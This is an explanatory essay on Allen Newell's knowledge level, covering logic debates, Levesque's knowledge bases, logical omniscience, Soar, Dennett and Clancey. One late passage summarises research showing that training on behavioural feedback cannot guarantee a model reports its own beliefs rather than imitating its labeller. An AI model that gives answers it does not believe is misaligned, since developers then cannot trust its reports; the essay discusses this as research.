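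Newell complained that McCarthy failed to separate the question of whether anyone can make a piece of knowledge explicit from the question of how to write it in logic. In one of McCarthy's puzzles, a program learns that Mary has the same telephone number as Mike, that Pat knows Mike's number, and that Pat dialled it. The program should conclude that Pat dialled Mary's number, but not that Pat *knows* Mary's number, because Pat may not know that the two share a telephone. The obvious logical formulations let "Mary's number" replace "Mike's number" everywhere, so they wrongly imply that Pat knows Mary's number. Newell's solution was to model Pat as a separate agent with a store of data, which has an entry for Mike and may have none for Mary. He admitted that his treatment was "a little cavalier". The problem is harder if the program knows only that Pat has either Mike's number or his address,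 because then no single model of Pat's memory is enough.

Robert Moore, of the research institute SRI International, based his reply to Newell on incomplete knowledge. He agreed entirely that logic is the right tool for analysis, but argued that agents also need it for reasoning. Suppose three blocks, A, B and C, stand in a row. A is green, C is blue, and the colour of B, in the middle, is unknown. There must be a green block next to one that isn't green, because if B is green, it is next to C, and if it isn't, it is next to A. Moore knew of no AI system that could reason by cases like this unless its builders had explicitly used logic. He pointed out that doctors reason this way when two possible diagnoses call for the same treatment.

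Moore also thought that Newell had misread the failures of the 1960s. One of his examples was the rule that a person is Jewish if their mother is. A program that works backwards from the question of whether Ruth is Jewish has to check her mother, then her maternal grandmother, and so on forever. A program that works forwards from the fact that her maternal grandmother is Jewish concludes that Ruth is too in two steps, then stops. Early theorem provers often used the same direction for every rule. Moore attributed their failures to how they controlled deduction and how their axioms were written, which in the slogan's terms is a problem of access.

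This dispute is partly about what counts as logic. A program might solve the puzzle by setting up two rows of blocks, one with B green and one with B some other colour, and inspecting each. Newell would presumably call these rows models. Moore would call the procedure logical because it handles the cases correctly, and he had given up trying to separate logical from non-logical representations. His definition is so broad that his claim is hard to refute, but it gives a programmer little guidance on what to build. In a later essay, *Rigor mortis*, Lawrence Birnbaum questioned whether logic "strictly speaking" had any special value for representing knowledge. He also accused the supporters of logic of treating perception, memory and the control of movement as outside AI.

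McCarthy (1990) still disagreed with Newell. *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense* ranked four uses of logic from least to most ambitious. It placed Newell's 1981 paper under the least ambitious, in which a machine stores no sentences and people ascribe beliefs to it only because doing so is useful. McCarthy had written about such ascription himself, but said it was "not where the main action is". The most ambitious use, still only a goal in 1990, was a database of general facts in logical form that any program could draw on. He expected better control of general reasoning to reduce or remove the need for special-purpose methods. Today's large language models draw on general facts for many tasks, but hold them in numerical weights, not logical sentences. In that respect, they fit Newell's view of logic as one candidate among many better than they fit McCarthy's goal.

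### Sorting other people's research

Newell used the distinction to describe what his colleagues had achieved. AI experiments need a complete program, so every study involves both knowledge and processing, but he thought most studies contributed mainly to one or the other.

He assigned MYCIN, Edward Shortliffe's program for diagnosing infections, to the knowledge level because its achievement was capturing what medical experts know. Programmers already understood its method of reasoning well. The method, called backward chaining, starts from a possible conclusion and looks for evidence to support it.

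Roger Schank's *conceptual dependency* was more controversial. It represents the meaning of a sentence as a diagram of states, actions and causes. Hayes had dismissed one such diagram as pretend English, with no effective way of knowing what it meant. Newell replied that its meaning lay in a simple model of the world. In this model, acts result in states, states enable or prevent further acts, and some objects have minds, so their thoughts can be reasons for what they do. Newell counted the model as a contribution to knowledge. Margie, the program that used it, relied on fairly ordinary techniques, but he didn't consider that a flaw, since nobody expects a program that solves differential equations to add to the mathematics. This was Newell's own interpretation of the diagrams, and Schank preferred to describe them as a causal syntax.

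Newell's example at the symbol level was Hans Berliner's backgammon program, which had beaten the world champion. It scored positions with a formula that combined many smaller ones, each suited to certain kinds of position. The score could jump when the program switched from one smaller formula to another, and Berliner found a way to make the transition gradual. Newell said that this technique added nothing to what anyone could state about backgammon.

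That verdict is hard to reconcile with Newell's claim, in the same paper, that if rearranging a program's processes leads it to choose an action it could not have chosen before, the programmer has probably brought in new knowledge. Berliner's smoothing did lead to different and better moves. It arguably added a true fact about backgammon, that two nearly identical positions are usually worth about the same. Separating knowledge from processing works well for MYCIN, where the medical rules are easy to tell apart from the reasoning method, but less well when the knowledge is built into the way a program calculates.

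### Defining a knowledge base by what it can be told and asked

Newell's account was informal. Hector Levesque gave part of the idea a mathematical form in *Foundations of a functional approach to knowledge representation* (1984), which defines a knowledge base by what users can tell it and ask it, and leaves out the structures inside. Brachman, Fikes and Levesque, in *Krypton*, had described an experimental system of this kind in October 1983. For statements about the world, Krypton offers two basic operations:

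- **Tell:** knowledge base × sentence → knowledge base
- **Ask:** knowledge base × sentence → yes, no or unknown

Tell takes a knowledge base and a sentence and returns a knowledge base whose theory of the world implies the sentence. Ask determines whether the sentence is true according to that theory. A similar pair of operations handles definitions, so a user can define "bachelor" and then ask whether every bachelor is a man.

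Krypton hides its data structures because people read too much into them. For example, people who see a diagram with igneous rock and a few other entries under "rock" may mistake the number of entries for the number of kinds of rock. This is a mistake because the language also allows descriptions like "large grey igneous rock", which appear in the diagram in the same way as "igneous rock".

Suppose a user tells a knowledge base that Elsie and Bessie are cows and that at least one of them is in Farmer Jones's field. The user later adds that Bessie is not there.

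| Question | Before the news about Bessie | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a cow in the field? | Yes | Yes |
| Is Elsie in the field? | Unknown | Yes |
| Do you know of a particular cow that is in the field? | No | Yes |

The third question is about the knowledge base as well as about cows. Levesque extended the language to allow such sentences, and his main technical result was that ordinary first-order logic can still represent the resulting knowledge. In this example, "the knowledge base knows that *x* is in the field" is at first true of nothing and later true only of Elsie, at which point the plain formula "*x* is Elsie" can replace it.

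Under Levesque's approach, two knowledge bases are the same if they would give the same answers to every question after being told the same things, even if one uses a network and the other uses a list. This is more precise than Newell's definition, because an observer can compare answers without guessing at goals. To get this precision, Levesque had to leave out goals and actions, so the principle of rationality does not apply to his knowledge bases.

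The problem of access also remains. For first-order logic, no procedure can always determine in finite time whether one sentence follows from others, so no program can answer every possible Ask correctly. Levesque's *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984) proposed an account of belief meant to be easier to compute with.

Everything that enters such a knowledge base also has to be a sentence. Newell's definition has no such restriction, because it counts whatever explains an agent's choice of action as knowledge. Under this definition, a cyclist could know how to take a corner even if they couldn't put any of that knowledge into a sentence to enter into Krypton.

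## How much behaviour can a knowledge-level description predict?

Newell defined knowledge by its effect on action, so a fair test of his account is whether an observer can predict what an agent will do from what it knows and wants. Newell thought the observer often can't. Sometimes a knowledge-level description gives no prediction, and sometimes it gives a wrong one because it includes conclusions that the agent has never reached.

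### The lady or the tiger

Newell illustrated radical incompleteness with Frank Stockton's short story "The Lady or the Tiger?" A king catches a princess's lover and tries him by making him choose between two identical doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a lady whom he will marry. Before the trial, the princess learns which door is which, and that the lady is her chief rival in beauty. At the trial, she nods slightly towards one of the doors. Her lover opens it without hesitating, and the story ends with the question of what came out.

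Stockton's story rules out a missing fact or goal that would settle the choice, which the neighbour might still suspect in the case of the woman who wants to get to work on time and spend nothing. The princess knows exactly what each nod will lead to. She wants her lover to live and doesn't want him to marry her rival, and neither door gives her both. Newell concluded that there need not be any further knowledge that would determine her choice, and wrote that "the dilemma belongs to the princess", not to the scientist. She did choose, but it doesn't follow that anyone can describe how she chose at the knowledge level.

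A utility function would remove the dilemma. If the lover's death scores 2 and his marriage to the rival scores 1, the princess sends him to the tiger. Newell allowed an agent particular preferences like this one, but not a complete set, which would make its goals and knowledge redundant as an explanation. There is also a practical difficulty, because the princess faces the choice only once and an observer could work out the scores only from the nod they are supposed to predict. If she had faced similar choices before, the observer could infer a lasting preference from them, just as he infers a lasting goal. Newell's refusal is therefore more convincing against invented scores than against preferences an observer can learn.

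Newell accepted these gaps because he saw the knowledge level as an attempt to build the best model of an agent from what an outside observer can find out. If that model has gaps, observers have to put up with them. He didn't estimate how common the gaps are, and the description may still work well where there are none.

### Knowing everything that follows

Suppose an observer writes down a set of statements, L, that an agent knows. Newell held that the agent also knows everything that follows logically from L, called the logical closure of L.

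The rules of arithmetic imply that 2021 is 43 times 47, so on Newell's account someone who knows the rules also knows this. If a friend offers her a prize for finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 2021, the principle of rationality predicts that she will name 43 and 47. But most people would be stuck for a while. If she tries dividing 2021 by the prime numbers in order, she finds one that works, 43, only on her fourteenth attempt. If her friend suggests 43 and 47, however, she can confirm the answer with one multiplication.

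The difference matters in security research, which has to reason about adversaries who cannot factor a large number, as Halpern and Pucella point out in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*. An eavesdropper who knew every consequence of arithmetic could factor any number, so a code that relied on the difficulty of factoring would be useless against him.

Philosophers had repeatedly considered the idea that knowledge is the closure of a set of statements, but had given it up because counterexamples are so easy to find, and in philosophy one counterexample can be enough to reject an idea. Newell adopted closure anyway, though he acknowledged in a footnote that the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka and Robert Moore both insisted that someone can know P, and know that P implies Q, without knowing Q.

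### An approximation and its correction

Newell defended the knowledge level by saying that it is only an approximation, and often a poor one. It is poor at predicting whether someone will remember a telephone number they have just looked up, or what they will know after briefly studying a new set of mathematical axioms. It is good at predicting that someone can find the bedroom in their own house, or that a person who knows arithmetic can add a column of numbers.

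Adding a column of numbers and factoring 2021 use the same knowledge of arithmetic. Adding follows a fixed routine that most people have practised, while factoring requires searching for divisors. But both answers follow from what the person knows, so a knowledge-level description does not distinguish the two tasks. Newell could tell which predictions to trust only because he already knew something about how people do arithmetic.

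He also saw that calling a theory an approximation can be "a general purpose dodge", because it excuses every failure equally well. Robert Hadley noticed a similar habit among AI researchers who worked on belief. According to *The Many Uses of 'Belief' In AI* (Hadley, 1989), when their theories turned out to have counter-intuitive features, they often replied that they were aiming for practical value, not an accurate account of the mind.

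Newell answered the worry by saying that a second, finer approximation already existed. AI researchers had spent 25 years building symbol-level models of how agents reach their actions by searching through possibilities and through stored data. When a knowledge-level prediction fails, such a model should explain why, and the explanation can itself be wrong. For example, if the woman factors numbers by trying the primes in order, she should factor 2019, which is 3 × 673, much sooner than 2021. If she doesn't, that model of her thinking is mistaken.

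This is a good reply where a detailed model exists, but Newell admitted that people have only crude models of everyday behaviour. People allow for forgetting, don't expect others to see every remote consequence of what they know, and expect less thought from someone who is hurried or under stress. Newell called these descriptions mixed models and thought they often did better than pure knowledge-level ones, though they were untidy and not always effective.

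An engineer who describes a computer at the symbol level can usually ignore its circuits unless something goes wrong, but someone predicting a person's behaviour often has to consider memory and time from the start. Newell concluded that a knowledge-level description is workable only alongside some symbol-level model. An observer can refute the two in combination, but the knowledge-level description alone is much harder to refute, because he can always blame a failed prediction on processes he has not described.

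### Explicit belief and awareness

Daniel Bobrow recalled that Newell was surprised and sorry that nobody had worked out the technical details of his way of looking at systems. Logicians did, however, study the problem of closure in detail.

Many formal theories of knowledge use possible worlds, which are complete and consistent ways that things might be. An agent knows a statement if it is true in every world that she considers possible. A commuter who hasn't heard whether there is a tram strike considers some worlds with a strike and some without, so she doesn't know either way. Writing K for "the agent knows that", this definition gives a law of closure:

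(Kφ ∧ K(φ ⇒ ψ)) ⇒ Kψ

If φ is true and implies ψ in all of the agent's worlds, then ψ is true in all of them too. She also knows every logical truth, however long, because logical truths hold in every world. This problem is called logical omniscience.

In 1984 Levesque proposed separating what an agent actually believes from what those beliefs imply. He replaced possible worlds with situations. A situation can be partial, so that some statements are neither true nor false in it, or incoherent, so that a statement is both true and false.

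- **Explicit belief, Bφ:** φ is true in every situation that the agent's beliefs allow.
- **Implicit belief, Lφ:** φ is true in every possible world that fits one of those situations.

Suppose the commuter's beliefs allow two situations. In the first, there is a strike and no trams run. In the second, there both is and isn't a strike, and nothing is settled about the trams. "There is a strike" is true in both situations. So is "if there is a strike, no trams run", because in logic this means "either there is no strike or no trams run", and "there is no strike" is true in the second situation. But "no trams run" is true only in the first. She therefore explicitly believes the two premises but not the conclusion. She does believe the conclusion implicitly, because no consistent world fits the second situation.

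The definition blocks the inference, but it is a strange explanation of why someone fails to draw a conclusion. A commuter who hasn't yet put two facts together doesn't seem to be treating it as possible that a strike is both on and off.

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern's *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985) introduced several logics in which agents are not omniscient. The 1988 journal version includes an analysis of another limitation of Levesque's system. If an agent counts as aware of a basic statement p when she explicitly believes "p or not p", then an agent who is aware of all the basic statements in a logical truth must explicitly believe that truth, even if it is too complicated for any person to follow.

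Their own repair makes awareness a separate condition:

Bφ ≡ Lφ ∧ Aφ

An agent explicitly believes φ exactly when she implicitly believes it and is aware of it. Her awareness can be any set of statements. Someone who knows arithmetic implicitly believes that 2021 is 43 times 47, but explicitly believes it only if that statement is in the set. The set can even contain "p and q" without "q and p". Levesque's system can't separate those two, because the same situations make both true. In *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief*, Giordani describes belief with awareness as the standard framework but proposes a different one.

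"Awareness" can't have its ordinary meaning here. If the friend asks whether 2021 is 43 times 47, the woman becomes aware of the statement in the ordinary sense. She already believes it implicitly, so by the definition she would believe it explicitly as soon as she heard the question, before doing any calculation. The definition avoids this only if the statement stays out of the set until she has done the calculation.

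If the set can contain any statements, no general laws about knowledge are left. Halpern and Pucella state a theorem that, for any finite list of statements, there is a model with awareness in which the agent knows exactly those statements. The theorem depends on allowing an agent who considers no world possible. If she must consider at least one possible, some limits return. For example, she can't know two statements that contradict each other. Even then, the theory does not predict what a particular person knows until someone explains how statements get into the set.

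Another approach they compare, *algorithmic knowledge*, provides such an explanation. An agent has a procedure that takes a statement and returns "yes", "no" or "?", and she knows the statement if the procedure returns "yes". Given the statement that 2021 has a factor other than 1 and itself, a procedure that tries only the first five primes returns "?", while one that tries the first fourteen returns "yes". This approach makes definite predictions, but only by including the processes of access in the definition of knowledge, which Newell wanted to avoid.

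Levesque (1989), in *A Knowledge-Level Account of Abduction*, later connected implicit and explicit belief using a limited form of abduction, which is reasoning from a statement to something that would explain it. He showed that an agent implicitly believes something exactly when repeating this limited step eventually leads to something she believes explicitly. Enough small steps therefore cover everything that unlimited reasoning would, but the theorem does not determine how many steps a given person will manage.

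### Soar as a test case

The same gap between an ideal agent and a real one can serve as a measure of intelligence. Rosenbloom and colleagues defined intelligence as closeness to a knowledge-level system, and in 1989 they examined their own program, Soar, by that measure. Soar is a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of memories and processes on which people can build programs for many tasks.

Soar treats every task as a search. In a sliding-tile puzzle, for example, it starts from one arrangement of the tiles and looks for a sequence of moves that leads to another. Its long-term memory consists of if-then rules, called productions. At each step, every rule whose conditions hold adds its conclusions to a temporary working memory. This may trigger further rules, and the process continues until no more apply. A fixed procedure then compares the preferences the rules have produced, such as "this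 move is better than that one", and selects a move. If the preferences conflict or don't determine which move to select, Soar reaches an impasse and creates a subgoal to resolve it.

Soar's knowledge can be more or less accessible. A single rule may supply a fact directly, or several rules may supply it together in one step. Otherwise Soar has to search for it under a subgoal. The search is slow, but Rosenbloom and colleagues thought that, with enough resources, it could recover anything that Soar knew at the knowledge level. For example, a Soar program might have a rule that links 2021 to its factors, 43 and 47, or it might have to search for them, but its knowledge-level description would be the same in either case. Soar can also save the result of a search as a new rule, through a learning process called chunking.

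They examined three kinds of knowledge. Procedural knowledge concerns the agent's own actions, episodic knowledge concerns what has happened to it, and declarative knowledge concerns what is true in the world. They judged that Soar handled procedural knowledge adequately, unsurprisingly, since they had partly designed it to do so. They had significant doubts about the other two, mainly because Soar could learn only by chunking.

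One of their examples is a memory test in which a person studies pairs of nonsense words, then sees the first word of each pair and has to give the second. Suppose Soar is learning that "gaf" goes with "bej". A new rule gets its conditions from the information Soar used to produce the result. Soar used the letter *b* to find "bej" in its memory, so the new rule requires a *b* as well as "gaf". The test shows only "gaf", so the rule doesn't apply, and Soar can't give the answer it has stored unless it already has part of it. Rosenbloom and colleagues avoided this problem by having the rule produce a partial description of the answer, that it begins with *b*, which Soar could then use to look up "bej".

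They considered adding separate mechanisms for learning facts and episodes, but advised against rushing to add them. New mechanisms can interfere with old ones, and researchers who add them too soon don't find out what the old ones can do.

Soar's designers made this assessment by judgement, without a numerical score for how close Soar came to the ideal. They examined how Soar accesses its knowledge, but not how its ways of making decisions and setting subgoals approximate the principle of rationality, which they called the most important part missing from the assessment.

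### Competence and performance

Even a complete assessment of this kind would measure a system's competence (what it could do with what it knows), not its performance (what it actually does, including its delays and mistakes). *The Knowledge Level Hypothesis*, a discussion from research on knowledge-based systems, also treats Newell's notion of knowledge as one of competence. Newell considered this an advantage because it lets designers discuss what a program could do before they know how to make it do so.

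Knowing how far two people fall short of the ideal would not help an observer predict which mistakes each will make. One may be slow at factoring and the other may forget telephone numbers, and both may fall equally far short. Soar's trouble with "gaf" and "bej" came from the way chunking chooses conditions for a rule, so predicting it would have required a description of that process.

Predicting performance therefore requires a more detailed model, but the added detail can make it harder to tell why the model's predictions succeed. *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* (1995), a critique in the journal *Cognition*, argues that Newell's case for building one broad theory of the mind did not deal adequately with "irrelevant specification". To make a program run, its builders have to settle many details that their psychological theory leaves open. If the program then behaves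 like a person, it may be unclear whether the theory or one of those details explains the match. So a good match with human behaviour is not enough to show that Soar's mechanisms are the right ones, though the critique doesn't conclude that broad theories are impossible.

### Constraints from content and from other people

Later work on cognitive architectures concentrated on mechanisms. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) describes how similarities among Soar, ACT-R and Sigma led to the Common Model of Cognition, an abstract specification for systems with human-like minds. ACT-R focuses more than Soar on modelling human psychology and on connections to the brain.

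The knowledge in these systems received less attention. Lieto, Lebiere and Oltramari (2017), in *The Knowledge Level in Cognitive Architectures*, complained that programs built on the architectures had too little knowledge, that it was too uniform in kind, and that most of it was prepared for one task. By then Soar had a separate memory for facts, but its programs still had no general knowledge of the world. The three researchers said that an observer could predict from these shortcomings, without studying how the programs worked, that their behaviour would be limited.

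A knowledge-level description generally predicts what an agent will fail to do for lack of knowledge more reliably than what it will succeed in doing. An observer who sees that a program has no information about birds can be fairly confident that it won't answer questions about them correctly, except by luck. If the program does have the information, the observer still needs to know whether it can find the right item in time.

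It is harder to tell whether the complaint about uniformity concerns the knowledge level or the symbol level. Psychologists have found that people sort things in several ways. Someone may recognise a dog by its resemblance to a typical dog, but recognise a penguin, which is not much like a typical bird, by remembering another penguin. Soar's concepts tended to be strict definitions, like that of a triangle. Lieto and his co-authors called this a problem at the knowledge level but looked for solutions at the symbol level. In Newell's terms, a stored example and a strict definition could be two encodings of the same knowledge. They differ in knowledge only if they would lead the agent to different answers, as they might with an unusual bird.

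In *Higher-level Knowledge, Rational and Social Levels Constraints of the Common Model*, published the following year, Lieto, Kennedy and colleagues considered what else the Common Model should include. They used Newell's later division of human action into bands by time scale, from fast biological events to social ones that may take months. Newell equated the rational band, which concerns knowledge, reasoning and goals, with the knowledge level.

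Predicting other people belongs partly to this band. Researchers have used ACT-R to model tests in which children must work out where one person thinks another will look for chocolate. The neighbour who has heard about the tram strike faces the same sort of problem, because he must separate what he knows from what the woman knows. Lieto and colleagues asked whether the Common Model should have separate memories for knowledge about oneself and beliefs about others. They also suggested a store of shared knowledge and social norms, with each agent holding a partial copy, and asked what kinds of learning an agent needs in order to learn by watching others.

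They reported that most researchers in the field thought planning, language and understanding other minds needed no special modules and should emerge from many short cycles of ordinary processing. Robert West and Korey MacDougall had argued in 2014 for more structure. An architecture such as ACT-R does not restrict what knowledge modellers put into it, so they can model any complex task in many ways, and they have produced a large collection of unrelated models. West and MacDougall proposed that knowledge at this level tends to be organised in particular ways, which a "macro-architecture" could describe. Lieto and colleagues suggested gathering the existing models of planning, task switching and similar activities, and looking for what they have in common.

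The constraints suggested in the 2018 paper would give the knowledge level some of the internal structure that Newell deliberately left out. They could also narrow down the many actions that his principle leaves open. An observer might then predict how someone is likely to handle an interruption while planning a journey, as well as which plans would get them there. However, the paper listed open problems and possible directions, and did not test whether the added constraints improve prediction.

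## Is the knowledge level real, or only an observer's description?

A description can predict well even when nothing in the world corresponds to it. Navigators have long found their position by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the Earth. The method works, although there is no such sphere. A knowledge-level description could likewise predict correctly what someone will do and still be only a useful fiction. Newell insisted it was more than that, but two of his readers, the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the AI researcher William Clancey, tied such descriptions much more closely to the people who make them.

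### Newell's case

Newell's main argument was that each level applies only to a special class of systems, so looking at a system in a certain way is not enough to give it a knowledge level. In his 1990 book, which Young and West quote, he called a system level "a property of nature".

Newell also argued from engineering. Each familiar computer level has what he called a technology, a routine way to build a system that matches a specification. For example, an engineer who has designed an adding circuit in terms of bits can order the parts and build it. But thinking of a new level is not enough to create a technology for it, because "Nature has a say in whether a technology can exist".

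Newell later applied this test to his own "problem-space computational model", which described a system by its possible states, its goal states and the knowledge it uses to choose its next step. The model seemed to belong between the symbol level and the knowledge level. Basden reports that Newell nevertheless assigned it to the symbol level, because he knew of no way to have a genuine level in between. He could have declared a new level if levels were only points of view.

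Basden posted questions about the knowledge level to an electronic bulletin board for AI researchers, and Newell's answers appeared in the AIList Digest (1988). Newell had come to see the knowledge level as just another level, with no special philosophical character. Engineers say "consider the circuit" without announcing that they are taking "the electronic-circuits stance", and Newell saw no more reason to talk about stances when discussing knowledge. He added that the choice of description is "always pragmatic" and depends on what people know about a system and why they are describing it. This is consistent with his realism, because an engineer can choose whether to think of a machine as circuits or as a program, but can't make a doorbell run a program by thinking of it as a computer.

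But the argument from special classes proves less than Newell needed. Only some plants are weeds, but which ones depends on what gardeners want. So a description can apply to some things and not others and still depend on people's interests. Newell's best reply would be that agents are unlike weeds, because nobody's wishes affect whether the principle of rationality predicts what an agent does.

The argument from technology is weaker still, because the knowledge level had no technology of its own. In 1980 nobody could routinely turn a specification of what a good doctor knows into a working program, and Basden wrote in 2001 that this was still far from routine. Newell hoped it would become routine. Anything a programmer builds in Lisp can automatically process symbols, and he imagined a technology in which anything a designer built would automatically be a rational agent. He called the idea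 "fairly speculative".

### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett's word "intentional" has a technical meaning that goes back to the philosopher Franz Brentano, who wrote in 1874. It applies to states that are *about* something, such as a desire for coffee or an expectation of rain, whether or not anyone does anything on purpose. According to Newell, Brentano's followers used this idea to separate the mental from the physical, which left a gap that nothing could bridge. If a machine was a physical object, nobody could say that it wanted anything. Newell praised Dennett for dropping that assumption. (Young and West quote Newell's words about the gap as though they described Dennett's own view, which is the reverse of what Newell wrote.)

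The intentional stance is a method of prediction. In the passage Young and West quote from Dennett's 1987 book, the observer decides to treat an object as a rational agent, then works out what the object ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what it ought to want. The observer then predicts that the object will pursue its goals based on its beliefs.

Suppose you are playing chess against a computer. Predicting its next move from the voltages in its circuits would be hopeless, and predicting it from the program would take far too long. It is much easier to assume that the computer wants to win and can see that your queen is undefended. In a passage that Stephen Stich quotes in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), Dennett held that we settle whether to treat a computer this way "pragmatically, without reference to whether the object really has beliefs".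 For Dennett, a computer is an intentional system if attributing beliefs and desires to it is the most efficient way to predict what it does.

Dennett's method has an advantage over Newell's position because people can use it on chess computers, cats and strangers without first settling what it takes to have a mind. Dennett is also explicit about what the observer contributes. He uses the word "ought" twice in his instructions, and the person making the prediction supplies the standard for what an agent ought to believe.

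Newell had "little doubt" that he and Dennett were describing the same class of systems, and that rationality played the same part in both accounts. He complained that Dennett gave no technical analysis of intentions and didn't work out in detail how the intentional description relates to a program. The main difference was that Dennett left the levels "in the eye" of the person describing the system.

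Dennett and Newell each commented on the other's work. A 1986 collection included Newell's chapter on the knowledge level and Dennett's commentary, *Is there an Autonomous 'Knowledge Level'?* (1986). "Autonomous" was Newell's word for a definition that refers to no other level. Two years later, the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Dennett's summary of his book with responses from other researchers and Dennett's general reply. In his short response, *The intentional stance and the knowledge level* (1988), Newell asked how the two ideas are related. That September he told readers of the AIList Digest that he didn't know what Dennett had said about the question, "if anything".

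Dennett also regarded the stance as more than a convenience. In *Precis of the intentional stance*, he argued that analyzing it supports a naturalistic theory of mental states and their relation to the workings of the brain. Young and West find his position confusing because, they write, he resists the idea that the stance is only a way of finding things out but seems unwilling to say outright that what it describes exists.

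Newell and Dennett agreed more than their slogans suggest. Both let the observer choose whether to describe something as an agent, and neither thought the observer could make the resulting predictions come true. They disagreed about whether having a knowledge level is a further fact about such an agent, beyond its predictability.

### Why Garfield opened the refrigerator

In *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, imagines watching a cat called Garfield walk to a refrigerator, open it, take out a plate of lasagne, a meat loaf and a carton of milk, and consume them all. The natural explanation is that Garfield wants to eat a lot of food and knows that everything in the refrigerator is food.

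Other explanations make the same behaviour equally rational. Garfield might want to gain as much weight as possible, in which case he would eat even when he wasn't hungry. Or he might believe that the refrigerator is about to explode, and that he can prevent this only by opening it and eating the contents. Observers reject the explosion explanation because it conflicts with what they know about cats and refrigerators, so what they ascribe to him depends partly on their own knowledge.

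More observation would help. If Garfield is hungry, we would expect him to eat a plate of lasagne he sees across the room, whereas fear of an exploding refrigerator would give him no reason to. Offering him food just after a large meal would help distinguish hunger from a wish to gain weight.

The description also depends on the observer in two other ways. First, to work out what Garfield will do, the observer has to run the calculation on another system, such as their own mind or a planning program. Dietterich suggests STRIPS, an early planning program, which fails to find some plans and can get stuck in endless loops. Garfield has shortcomings too, but probably different ones. Second, the observer has to decide what Garfield learns from what he sees, and different systems can interpret the same scene in very different ways. Part of Dietterich's reason for saying that Garfield knows there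 is lasagne across the room is that it looks like lasagne to us.

None of this refutes Newell. There might be a fact about why Garfield ate even if nobody watching him could discover it, just as a patient might have one of two diseases that cause the same fever even if a doctor can't tell which. But by Newell's definition of knowledge, if two ascriptions gave the same predictions in every possible situation, both would be right. A realist who thinks only one is right needs to appeal to something besides behaviour.

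Dietterich also noticed that when an observer works backwards from actions to knowledge, the goals the observer ascribes never conflict, because any conflict inside the agent has ended by the time it acts. If Garfield hesitates between sleeping and eating and then gets up, an observer who sees only the action will say that he wanted food. In "The Lady or the Tiger?", Stockton tells readers about the princess's dilemma, but someone in the arena who saw only her nod, and later saw what was behind the door, would ascribe a simple preference to her.

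The backward method also threatens Newell's argument from special classes because, as Dietterich points out, it always succeeds with past behaviour. An observer could say that a stone in a field wants to stay where it is and knows that doing nothing will achieve this. If every object has a knowledge-level description of this kind, the systems that have one are not a special class.

Dennett can exclude the stone easily, because physics predicts the stone's behavior at least as well and with less trouble. Newell needs a different answer, since he doesn't want the reality of the level to depend on convenience. He could say that an agent's actions change with its circumstances in ways that serve its goals. A cat that wants to stay on a chair digs in its claws when someone tries to lift it, while a stone does nothing. An observer could still reply that the stone knows it has no claws, but this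 ascribed knowledge only repeats what the stone does and no longer helps to predict anything.

A similar problem arises in training AI systems. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describe a system that learns from a human engineer's labels to classify computer code as correct or incorrect. If all the training labels are right, a system that reports what it believes about the code gives the same answers as one that predicts what the engineer would say, except on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method can't guarantee an honest system if it uses only feedback on behaviour and doesn't favour one equally capable system over another.

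Their theorem concerns training, not what it means to have knowledge, and it doesn't support the view that there is no fact of the matter about what a system knows. The honest system and the imitator would answer some questions differently, but the developers can't mark those answers correctly, so they can't reliably tell from past behaviour which system they have.

### Clancey and the agent's surroundings

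Clancey, who worked on expert systems (programs that reproduce specialists' performance), went further than Dennett. In *The Knowledge Level Reinterpreted* (1989), he argued that a knowledge-level description covers an agent and its environment together, is relative to an observer's point of view, and cannot be reduced to mechanisms inside the agent.

He begins with tennis elbow, which develops over time as the player and the environment interact, so processes in the arm or on the court alone can't explain it. His second example is a computer at a Stanford computer centre that crashed every year when the first October rains soaked the telephone lines to Santa Cruz, which then sent it many spurious signals. Replacing circuit boards would not have stopped the crashes.

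Clancey thinks human knowledge is something an observer ascribes to a person to explain what that person repeatedly does in certain surroundings. On this view, looking for the knowledge inside the person would be what Gilbert Ryle called a category mistake, like visiting every college of a university and then asking where the university is.

He then takes what he calls "a much bolder leap", arguing that a representation exists only in a form that someone can perceive, such as a statement, a drawing, a computer program or silent speech. On this view, when people talk, they are not translating sentences already stored in their heads. Different observers may need different descriptions for different purposes, and their readers will interpret those descriptions in turn.

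Clancey supports this by reinterpreting several sentences in which Newell described how odd the knowledge level is. The table's middle column gives the explanation from Newell's own paper.

| Newell's words | Newell's explanation | Clancey's reading |
|---|---|---|
| We can only imagine knowledge "as the result of interpretive processes operating on symbolic expressions" | Processes extract knowledge from the expressions that a system holds | People generate knowledge by commenting on the meaning of structures they perceive |
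| Observer and agent run "without there being any physical structure that is the knowledge" | Each has a symbol system that lets it act as if it had the knowledge | Hidden representations do not produce intelligent behaviour, which creates representations where people can see or hear them |
| Knowledge "can only be created dynamically in time" | A complete table of knowledge would be infinite, so an agent produces entries as it needs them | An observer generates knowledge, from some point of view, while making sense of things |
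| The model of the agent uses "information external to the agent" | An observer can predict an agent's actions without knowing how it processes information | The description explains behaviour by the interaction between agent and environment |

Clancey rightly calls these reinterpretations. He keeps Newell's denial that any single structure is the knowledge, but drops Newell's claim that what the agent "really has" is a symbol system.

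He has a good point about the environment. Newell said that computer levels describe a system and not its surroundings. But Newell also said that knowledge is "defined entirely in terms of the environment of the agent", since that is what an agent's goals and actions concern. The woman on her way to work knows where the tram stops, and nobody could state that knowledge without mentioning the tram, the street and the stop, which are all outside her. The knowledge level differs from the level of bits in this respect, and Newell did not include the difference in his list of surprises.

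But it doesn't follow that the description depends on who is looking. Tennis elbow results from a history of playing tennis, but the player has it whether or not anyone diagnoses it, and a doctor can find the damaged tendon in the arm. The woman's knowledge of the tram stop might similarly have a history that involves the city and a present basis in her brain. Clancey's examples support his claim that agent and environment belong in one description. They give much weaker support to his claims that this description is relative to an observer and that nothing in the agent corresponds to it.

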